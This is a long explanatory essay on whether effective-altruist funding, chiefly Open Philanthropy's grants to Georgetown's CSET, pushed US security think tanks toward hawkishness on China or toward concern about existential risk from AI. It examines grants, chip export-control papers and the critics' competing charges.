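# Did effective-altruist money push US security think tanks towards hawkishness on China or towards concern about existential risk?

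## The funder, the two criticisms and what would count as evidence

Think tanks are research organisations that try to shape government policy. National security think tanks in the Washington area publish reports, brief congressional staff and place their own staff in government, and they are funded largely by grants and contracts. Since the late 2010s, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for much of their work on artificial intelligence. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its founders and many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort and money do the most good.

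Critics of this funding make two nearly opposite accusations. Some say the money carried fears of an AI catastrophe into national security policy, at the risk of handing the lead in AI to China. Others say it turned a concern for safety into restrictions on selling chips to China and talk of a race. Both groups can point to real grants, reports and policies, but they disagree about what the grants changed.

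### Effective altruism and its largest funder

Effective altruism began as a way of thinking about charity. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The idea was to compare causes by the good each dollar does, and the early favourites were malaria prevention and, later, farm animal welfare.

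Part of the movement then applied the same reasoning to future generations. If their lives count, preventing a disaster that would wipe out humanity could outweigh almost any other good deed, even if the disaster is unlikely. Philosophers call this view longtermism, and they call the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future existential risk. In AI, the fear is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, might pursue aims its makers did not intend and that nobody could stop it. Critics, including Techdirt in *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, see the turn from global poverty to AI as a betrayal of the movement's original pitch. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, described the reasoning to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy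 boom*, as a bet on an unlikely outcome with very large stakes.

Moskovitz and Tuna launched the organisation in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. It has since given away about $7 billion, most of it from their fortune, with a good part going to global health and animal welfare. Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label now carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. He still holds to the movement's aim, and the foundation still pays for much of its infrastructure.

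The AI programme is younger. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date it to 2016, under Holden Karnofsky, and put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. The foundation committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

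Those figures cover technical research, security and field-building (recruiting and training people and starting new organisations), so they are a poor guide to what Washington think tanks received. They still matter for the think tanks because a funder of this size is hard for anyone in the field to ignore. It also now decides faster, because a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation has also hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work there.

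### The funder's own reasoning

Luke Muehlhauser, who has long worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, explained them in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He opened with an example from 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report for it, and Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within weeks the senators had assembled support for a programme, which Carter helped to draft, to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser added that he did not think AI resembled loose nuclear weapons, but the example does show what Open Philanthropy would count as success: a foundation pays for security research, the research reaches a few legislators at the right moment, and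 the law changes. Open Philanthropy was open about its ambition to influence policy.

The funder was much less sure which policies it wanted. Muehlhauser was concerned with "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he could not say with confidence which intermediate goals would make its arrival go well. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might shift development to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics easier by making everyone richer, or might leave too little time for precautions. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would help or harm.

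A footnote gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. A second grant of the same size has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 minus 20, or 20 units, at $50,000 a unit. Shifting 20 percentage points of probability from no effect to harm therefore halves the grant's expected value, and if the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero.

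This matters for the dispute over China because a grant that strengthens the case for chip restrictions is a very clear example of sign uncertainty. Restrictions might slow a dangerous rival, or they might convince it that it is in a race. By its own method, the foundation should have rated such work much lower unless it had good reason to think the effect was positive.

In 2020 the foundation had no settled list of policy goals, and Muehlhauser wrote that its expectations were still in flux. It therefore favoured grants that looked useful under many assumptions: research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for talented people, and better advice to governments. He named technological competition between great powers as one subject for advice, and his examples were Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, a foreign-policy institute.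 He also wrote that the foundation would support useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in transformative AI.

Another footnote lists all 37 grants to date with some AI governance purpose, going back to 2015. Ten of them went to five American security and foreign-policy research bodies: the two above, RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The earliest of the ten dates from 2017. So the funder, which said it had not yet decided what the think tanks ought to recommend, began supporting them early.

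Karnofsky took up the China question more directly a year later in a post on his blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). He contrasted two ways of looking at very powerful AI. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is haste. The worst outcome is AI with aims of its own, the next worst is a fierce contest between countries that already have the technology, and the better outcomes involve negotiation and time to reflect. People who hold this frame want more trust between major powers, and one of his examples of useful action is pushing back against hawkish foreign policy. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops the technology first, and people who hold it tend to favour speed and an adversarial foreign policy.

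The competition frame draws on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, strategists' term for a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. "Race framing" means describing AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win, which comes naturally to anyone who believes that AI could confer such an advantage. It often goes with hawkishness on China, which means support for denying China technology or outcompeting it as an adversary, rather than for negotiation or exchange.

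Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition. He wrote that it is easier to get excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding an impersonal disaster, that people are overconfident about who the good guys are, and that building up a favoured country's AI is lucrative. This suggests that Karnofsky, who had built the AI programme, did not set out to fund a race. But he took both competition and caution seriously, and he noted that someone who cares chiefly about caution might still want one country to move quickly, so that it gains a clear enough lead to slow down later and take care. Someone worried about existential risk can therefore arrive at a position very like hawkishness without changing their beliefs about the danger of AI.

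How many people moved from concern about existential risk to hawkishness on China depends partly on how hard they think it will be to make AI do what its makers intend. Those who expect it to be very hard mostly favour caution, because they think any race would end badly whoever won. Those who expect it to be easy worry more about who wins. Karnofsky cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the danger below 5% and others above 95%. A funder that recruits from such a group will not get a single view on China policy.

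In April 2023 Muehlhauser proposed specific policies in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), offering them in no particular order and as personal opinions, not the foundation's. Several concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Compute is the input to AI that a government can most easily count or withhold, because chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, while data, algorithms and finished models can be copied. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting access to compute. Muehlhauser wanted security features on advanced chips, a register of where the chips are, licences for very large clusters and a way to shut clusters down in an emergency. Other items on his list, such as safety testing, incident reporting and clearer liability for developers,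 have no bearing on China.

Muehlhauser's list does include export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, but he proposed them for the most powerful AI models, whatever the destination country. He deliberately left out controls on chips and chipmaking machines, which the United States had already imposed in October 2022. He wrote in a footnote that those had "both pros and cons", though his other ideas might need them, because the controls on chipmaking machines help to preserve a single supply chain to which later safeguards could apply. In the same footnote he leaned against subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, because he thought they probably bring dangerous AI closer. A China hawk would normally want the subsidies as much as the controls, so this is one of the few issues on which caution about AI and hawkishness on China lead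 to different policies, and Muehlhauser favoured the cautious one.

He later sounded warmer about the chip controls. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his forum name, he listed them among examples of what was "arguably" concrete progress on worst-case AI risks, and credited such progress to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. He did not say that his foundation had paid those people. Still, critics have reason to quote him, because he was a senior grantmaker there and had come to count the decade's best-known hawkish technology policy as a gain for safety.

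### The Anthropic stake

Another complaint concerns the donors' own money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees who wanted a stronger emphasis on safety. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. According to a New York Times account reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Moskovitz had served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had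 invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

Critics see a conflict of interest because the same donors support many of the groups that warn about AI, propose rules for it or assess the companies. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, made the most sweeping version of this charge. He alleged that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds the Anthropic shares, that their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months, and that the groups dependent on this money can neither risk harming Anthropic nor stop warning about AI. The figures are his own, and no public document establishes where the shares are held. Giving them to a nonprofit removes the couple's private gain, but the foundation that holds them still benefits when the price rises because it can give away more.

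This dependence may grow. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects to receive part of the new wealth from the company's flotation. Berger replied that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". TNW, a technology news site, noted that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate gifts all come from the same few companies. When Muehlhauser published his list of policy ideas, he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares, and he said so in the list.

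The stake in Anthropic explains less about the think tanks than critics suppose. Anthropic did not exist when the foundation made the ten early grants to security bodies, so it cannot have motivated them. From 2021 onwards the suspicion is fair, and it fits either criticism, because Anthropic's leaders have supported both safety rules and strict limits on chip sales to China. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it. By contrast, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement is too close to the companies to restrain them. Hauser (2026), writing from the left in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, doubts that people who truly expected human extinction would be so unwilling to sacrifice their other preferences.

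### The charge that the money spread fear of catastrophe

This criticism reached a wide audience in 2023, when Politico reported on the foundation's links to RAND and to congressional staff. It has since become the position of the Trump administration. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's adviser on AI, argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced Sacks's argument to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt put their funding at more than $1 billion, from a few donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. That is plausible given the foundation's own figures, since the $330 million it had given by 2023 and its totals for the next two years add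 up to roughly $850 million, though the categories may not match exactly.

Sacks's evidence that the money worked is weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. The two countries differ in many ways besides their philanthropy, so this comparison cannot isolate the money's effect. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the subjects the billionaires talk about.

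In September 2026, after several prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration criticised effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called the ideology "pretty dystopian", and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over as a hoax. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes another post, on 16 September, from an account linked to the department, that said the United States would never be an effective altruist country. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to bully the military into submission.

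In substance, the charge is about China. Officials argue that people who fear catastrophe want regulation, which would slow American companies but not China. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, said that safety advocates show no regard for the main consequence of their campaign, "that America will fall behind in the global AI race". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes him from a New York Post article, which also reported a figure from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy called the article deceptive. The $5.9 billion is hard to read as AI money, because Coefficient Giving has given only about $7 billion to all causes since 2011, including malaria and shrimp welfare.

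Forlini offered a political reading of the campaign, in which attacking the movement lets opponents of regulation discredit a broader anxiety before it turns into law. That may well be so, but it would not make the charge false. The charge is limited because Sacks and the Pentagon talk mostly about public opinion and regulation. They say little about what security think tanks wrote, or about the grantees who spent these same years urging Washington to keep advanced chips out of China.

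### The charge that the money spread hawkishness

The opposite criticism starts with those grantees. Writers in the socialist magazine Jacobin argue that billionaires' money is helping to present a new cold war as an effort to save humanity. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and China specialist, argues that exaggerated ideas about AGI and decisive advantage drove the chip controls, and that the controls make a dangerous contest more likely.

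A related left-wing view focuses on American companies and gives China little attention. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) interpreted Politico's reporting as evidence that a network was writing rules that suit Silicon Valley. On that account, talk of catastrophe gave established firms useful cover, whether or not the think tanks believed it.

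Evidence for one charge does not count against the other, because a grantee may have moved towards hawkishness on China, towards concern about existential risk, towards both or towards neither. The two therefore need separate measurement. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy supports, sent the White House its recommendations in 2023. Its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* asks for a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces the chip controls. The same short list asks that developers report their largest training runs, so the document does not clearly support one charge over the other. People worried about AGI also disagree about China policy. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes some who want a Manhattan Project to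 beat China and others who want international coordination, and some who want export controls and others who want to lift them.

### Selection, steering and the tests

Funding can be linked to a view through selection or steering. In selection, the funder picks people who already hold the view, and the grant amplifies it without changing their minds. In steering, the money changes what a researcher or institution studies or concludes. Most people mean steering when they say that a donor bought a think tank. Selection is less scandalous but can matter as much. If a foundation pays for ten analysts with the same opinion to publish and brief Congress, and their equally capable opponents get no such support, Congress hears mostly from the ten.

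Selection can produce a result that nobody intended. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this point to Anthropic's wealth and predicts that organisations whose work is compatible with the company will be in a position to receive money from it, while those calling for the company to stop mostly will not. It adds that everyone involved may be acting in good faith.

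Muehlhauser acknowledged in his forum posts that Good Ventures, which funds the foundation, does not think itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said that his team recommends such work to other donors and is short of good proposals, not money. A critic in the same thread answered that those donors turn down most of what the foundation sends them, so anyone founding an organisation still has a reason to keep away from the right. If this restriction had a strong effect, it should have reduced the number of conservative hawks among the grantees. It would not have reduced the number of Democratic hawks, and a Democratic administration imposed the October 2022 controls.

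Telling selection from steering, and either of them from coincidence, takes several kinds of evidence, and none is decisive alone.

The size of a grant matters only relative to the recipient's budget. A million dollars is negligible to a large institute but can keep a small one open. If an organisation would not exist without its funder, there is no record from before the funding to compare with, so steering is nearly impossible to detect. Researchers should look instead at selection, in the choice of its founders.

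Timing is the easiest test and often the most informative. If an analyst called for chip controls before the first grant arrived, the grant did not give him the idea. If he began calling for them afterwards, the funder may have steered him, but world events over the same months could also explain the change.

A grant's terms can also earmark it for a purpose. Muehlhauser's list of 37 grants includes several for named people, among them Paul Scharre and Richard Danzig at the Center for a New American Security and Andrew Lohn at RAND. A grant to a named person with a public record is selection almost by definition. A grant for a topic can steer attention, for example towards AI and away from shipbuilding, without changing the conclusions. General support gives the recipient the most freedom, though one hoping for a renewal may still feel somewhat constrained.

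The published output of funded think tanks has to be compared with that of think tanks without the grants. If both groups became more hawkish between 2018 and 2023, the shift at the funded ones is not evidence that the grants caused it. Useful evidence would be a difference between the groups, in what they recommend or how often they mention extinction, that appeared after the grants and cannot be explained by who already worked there.

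An effect on policy is even harder to establish. The evidence is stronger if officials adopted a proposal that only the funded body had made, or if its staff held the relevant posts when the government wrote the rule. Effective altruists themselves insist on a further standard, which Campos and Schiff explain with a researcher called Alice. The effect of her grant is the difference between what she produces and what would have happened without her, when someone else might have taken the money or ten other teams might have found the same result. They apply this standard to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some in the movement think the grant sped up a dangerous technology, and others think OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. Nobody has settled that argument, although it concerns a single grant to one company. It is harder still to judge the effect of a think-tank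 report that passed through a dozen offices before it reached a regulation.

The two charges differ in how strong the rival explanations are. For hawkishness there is a very strong one, which is that Washington was turning against China anyway. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell (2019), who both took senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021, wrote that the United States was in the middle of its most consequential foreign-policy rethink since the Cold War, and that a consensus had formed that the era of engagement with China was over. On their account, an analyst in Washington did not need a grant to be hawkish. Any effect of the money has to be visible beyond that wider shift, perhaps in which controls officials chose or how soon they acted.

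Concern about existential risk had no comparable momentum in Washington before the end of 2022. Then ChatGPT appeared, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those events would have brought the subject to security think tanks even without philanthropy. They were not entirely independent of it, however, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, was an Open Philanthropy grantee. The years before ChatGPT are more informative about this criticism, because a security analyst who wrote about extinction then had few reasons to do so apart from philanthropic funding.

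## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has depended on Open Philanthropy more than any other security think tank the foundation has funded. It opened in 2019 with the foundation's money and had little other income for its first few years. Because CSET has no record from before this funding, the useful evidence is whom the foundation chose, what it said it wanted, what the analysts wrote, and whether the foundation kept funding CSET after seeing the results.

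### The founders and the money

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the centre, and gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Much of its case rested on the founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on a commission that Congress had created in 2018 to study AI and national security. He had also worked for years in global health. The foundation's staff believed he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and was unusually alert to the risks of new technology. Helen Toner, the centre's director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

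The rest of the founding team came largely from the security world. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. The foundation openly selected the team, but chose a mix of two leaders close to its own outlook and several analysts who brought the concerns of the intelligence agencies.

The grant's stated purpose was close to the opposite of hawkish. The foundation's staff endorsed an argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that national security officials are too preoccupied with technological superiority. Superiority does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part, such as an arms race or a crisis in which each side feels it must strike first. The staff wrote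 that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse. They also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on premature regulation. They said they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

Three more grants followed.

| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the centre, with an initial focus on security and AI |
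| January 2021 | $8 million | General support, which Open Philanthropy intended particularly for work on security and AI |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support, again from the AI programme of Open Philanthropy |
| After August 2021 | $3.33 million over three years | A study of risky "dual-use" research in the life sciences, for the biosecurity programme of Open Philanthropy |

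The four grants total $105.25 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower figure of $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which probably leaves one of them out. CSET announced that its main funder had raised its support by $42 million, almost exactly the sum of the last two grants. Adding that to the launch grant gives $97 million, so the missing grant appears to be the $8 million from January 2021. CSET's own total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 is consistent with all four grants. Spread over those seven years, the grants average roughly $15 million a year, and by the end of 2021 they supported more than 50 full-time staff.

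The foundation's actions in 2021 are more revealing than what it wrote in 2019. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, the event that was supposed to prompt a reconsideration. By then CSET had also published its main papers urging controls on chipmaking machines. Five months later the foundation committed almost $39 million more. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, quotes Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, calling the first money "basically a risk" and the new money "a huge tangible validation" of the centre's work and its effect on policy. It is hard to believe that the foundation objected to the chip papers, but that does not mean it had asked for them. Most of the money was general support, and Murdick said that it gave his staff more freedom to look for the most important problems.

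Other early donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, which had accident risk as one of its four themes. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation later gave the same programme $500,000, according to CSET. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given more than $10 million cumulatively. It lists Google.org, the Musk Foundation, Hewlett, McGovern and two others at between $1 million and $10 million each.

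The list for 2025 alone is very different. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the donors above $1 million are Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Hewlett are in the next bracket, and Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller amounts. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears. However, the list covers only new gifts, and the centre may still have been spending Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, which it expected to last through 2025.

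### The argument for withholding the machines

The CSET work that critics cite most is a series of papers on computer chips that analyst Saif Khan wrote, alone or with colleagues, between December 2019 and January 2021. The papers start from the premise of compute governance, that hardware is the easiest part of AI to control. *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann, covers processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. It estimated that the same AI work could cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. It also calculated that a chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor was equivalent to 26 years of normal progress in ordinary processors. A country that could not get the newest chips would therefore find it nearly impossible to stay at the frontier of AI.

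China could buy such chips but could not make them. Engineers grade chips by the size of their transistors in nanometres, and smaller transistors make a chip faster and cheaper to run. In 2020 the best factories, in Taiwan and South Korea, were making 5-nanometre chips, while China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had just begun making small quantities of 14-nanometre chips. State subsidies equalled more than 40% of SMIC's revenue, compared with 1% to 3% for its foreign rivals.

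SMIC also relied on imported machines. To make a chip, a factory deposits thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, prints a pattern on each layer with light and etches away the unwanted material. The printing step, photolithography, uses the most complex and expensive machines, and Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified it as the main chokepoint. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sold the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for 5-nanometre chips, at more than $100 million each. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan sold the next most advanced machines, used for chips from 45 down to 7 nanometres. American and Japanese companies dominated the market for machines that deposit, etch and measure. Khan thought it very likely that China would fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years, because it lacked experienced engineers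 and the incumbents were far ahead.

If the three governments blocked the sales, Khan expected the Chinese factories to fall back eventually to 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or less. Machines for 45 nanometres and below were already on the control lists, but governments often granted licences to export them. Khan suggested a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless there is a good reason to grant it.

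Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated the effect in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper published with the Brookings Institution. They assumed that China's existing machines would wear out without replacement and that its factories for chips of 45 nanometres and below would close. Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity would then fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. With advanced chips weighted more heavily, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%, which they described as "effectively ending China's hope of competing in advanced chip production" for the foreseeable future. Carrick Flynn had come to CSET from GovAI, then at Oxford, and later ran for Congress.

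They expected allied companies to lose little in the long run, because the world would want as many chips as before and factories elsewhere would buy the machines. This is the most optimistic part of the argument, given that Khan's earlier figures showed Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, earning 30% of its revenue in China and Nikon 28%.

Khan and Flynn wanted to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, not to impose an embargo. Democracies would go on selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, partly because refusing would give Chinese factories a captive market, but they would not sell to the Chinese military or surveillance agencies. As long as China could not make its own advanced chips, the sellers could decide what it used them for.

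*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) extended the plan to materials and design software, with a decision tree for choosing among the options. Controls on design software and chip designs were the fallback if controls on factories failed. A companion paper, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, 2021), examined each stage of the industry to find where the United States and its allies had most leverage. Khan still wanted to avoid unilateral controls where other countries could supply the same thing. He also suggested offering China looser controls in return for lower subsidies.

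All these papers give conventional security reasons. Khan and Flynn cited weapons, surveillance and human rights, with nuclear weapons design and hypersonic missiles among their examples. Neither they nor Khan, in his 2019 paper, cited loss of control over AI. Khan came nearest to the funder's concerns in his 2021 paper, where he warned that China might start arms races and hoped that democracies would see AI developed "safely and ethically". To a reader who knew nothing about effective altruism, the papers would look like ordinary, rather technical work on competition with China.

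Khan's reasons do not sound much like the foundation's. It had criticised the pursuit of technological superiority, while he was explaining how to preserve it. He also recommended financial incentives for advanced chip factories in the United States, a policy that Muehlhauser, who handled the CSET grants, later leaned against. If the funder had dictated the conclusions, the two would probably have agreed about subsidies. The controls, however, could slow China without speeding up American AI, which someone mainly afraid of a race to AGI might want. Such a person also had good tactical reasons to write about missiles and surveillance, which officials already cared about. Khan may have reasoned this way, but his papers do not show it.

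The idea also had sources outside longtermism. Khan cited the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on chokepoints. Their theory of "weaponized interdependence" describes how a state that controls the hubs of a global network can cut off its adversaries. He also cited work on strategic assets by Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI, and Jeffrey Ding. By April 2020 the Dutch government had already decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, which Khan and Flynn praised as a start on the approach they were proposing. CSET contributed a detailed analysis of which machines mattered, who sold them and what a wider refusal to export them would do.

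### Work that played down China's strength

During the same years, other CSET analysts were telling Washington that it overestimated China. In December 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold used public documents to estimate that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They had low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that American commentators' claims of tens of billions a year were wrong.

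Matheny also disputed China's supposed data advantage. Because China has a huge population and loose privacy rules, many people assumed that it had more of the data that AI learns from. Matheny, who helped write a report on the subject, objected that data is not "a general-purpose resource", according to an item on CSET's website. Records of shopping habits in Chinese cities, for example, are little help in training a system to recognise submarines. The report concluded that people had greatly exaggerated China's advantages, and Matheny advised building on American strengths such as basic research.

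The third subject was immigration. In September 2025, Toner told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that when CSET opened, the common view in Washington was that skilled immigrants helped the economy but could only harm national security, since they might leak secrets or take their skills home. CSET's early work showed how far American technology relied on immigrants, who by her account make up 30% to 40% of most of the relevant groups and sometimes well over half. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET followed the careers of people with doctorates from leading American AI programmes. They found that the large majority of the foreign graduates stayed in the country, which undercut the idea that American universities were training China's workforce.

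Research that eases fears of China can still support competing with it. Matheny wanted the United States to compete more intelligently, and Toner called the ability to attract foreign talent an asymmetric advantage. CSET's findings about China's weakness even helped the case for chip controls, because withholding chipmaking machines only works against a country that cannot build its own. Khan's argument rested on evidence that China was further behind than its subsidies suggested. An official who read this research could become calmer about Chinese AI, or could decide it was time to press the American advantage.

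### Accidents and great-power relations

The safety work was closer to what the foundation had said it wanted. In March 2021, Tim Rudner and Toner began a series of short introductions for policymakers. They sorted AI safety into problems of robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), assurance (whether people can understand and monitor what it does) and specification (whether it pursues the goal its designers intended). A second paper explained adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another.

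Arnold and Toner followed in July 2021 with a paper on AI accidents. They used past failures in AI and older technologies to construct realistic scenarios of what similar failures might do as AI systems spread. They recommended that governments share information about accidents, fund safety research, develop standards and testing, and work with other countries.

In December 2019, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania drew lessons for AI from earlier dealings between rival powers and argued for practical engagement with China and Russia on safety and stability, despite mutual distrust. Of CSET's early work, their paper comes closest to the concern about arms races in the 2019 grant announcement.

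This record gives limited support to the charge that the money brought fear of catastrophe into security policy. CSET wrote about AI safety repeatedly before ChatGPT appeared, so the money did put the subject in front of officials. But its analysts presented safety as a matter of reliability, in terms a Pentagon engineer would recognise. Rudner and Toner's third category, specification, includes the problem at the root of fears about AGI, but readers could take it as a warning about badly designed software.

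### Whether CSET calmed or inflamed the rivalry

Effective altruists disagree about how the centre affected relations between the US and China. Some who followed its early years, when Matheny ran it with Open Philanthropy's support, remember it as a calming influence. They say its analysts and the effective altruists around them wanted to correct false beliefs about Chinese AI, partly because those beliefs made an arms race more likely. They see the export controls as an ambiguous exception, because the controls held China back without pushing American companies any faster towards AGI.

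Others answer that the controls are a central example of hawkishness. They argue that a policy designed to keep a country from making advanced chips is openly hostile, and that it pushes the two economies apart, so each side has less to lose from a race. Khan's own work partly supports them. In 2019 he warned that controls could raise tensions with China and lead it to retaliate, and that equipment makers might move to countries without controls, as American satellite companies had done. Khan and Flynn took a firmer line four months later.

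The accusation spread beyond the movement through Jacobin. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised a Jacobin article by Jacob Davis, which argued that longtermists had been key players in the October 2022 decision to restrict chip sales. One reply to the post partly agreed, and observed that organisations with longtermist origins had very often become competitors in the AI arms race. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further and claimed that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. That claim rests heavily on the government jobs that people from the centre later took, which gave them an opportunity to shape the rule but do not show that the centre directed it.

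Both sides can cite CSET papers, but the critics have the better case about which papers mattered most. The research on Chinese spending and data may have made some officials less alarmed, but there is no clear decision that it changed or prevented. The proposals on chipmaking machines resemble what the United States later did, and Toner accepts that CSET's analysis was influential in the first restrictions. According to the summary published with her interview by Wiblin, she thinks the original case for controlling the machines was strategically sound, but that policy then drifted mistakenly to the chips while the controls on machines were poorly implemented. She said there has been "very little agreement" about what the controls are for, because "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on.

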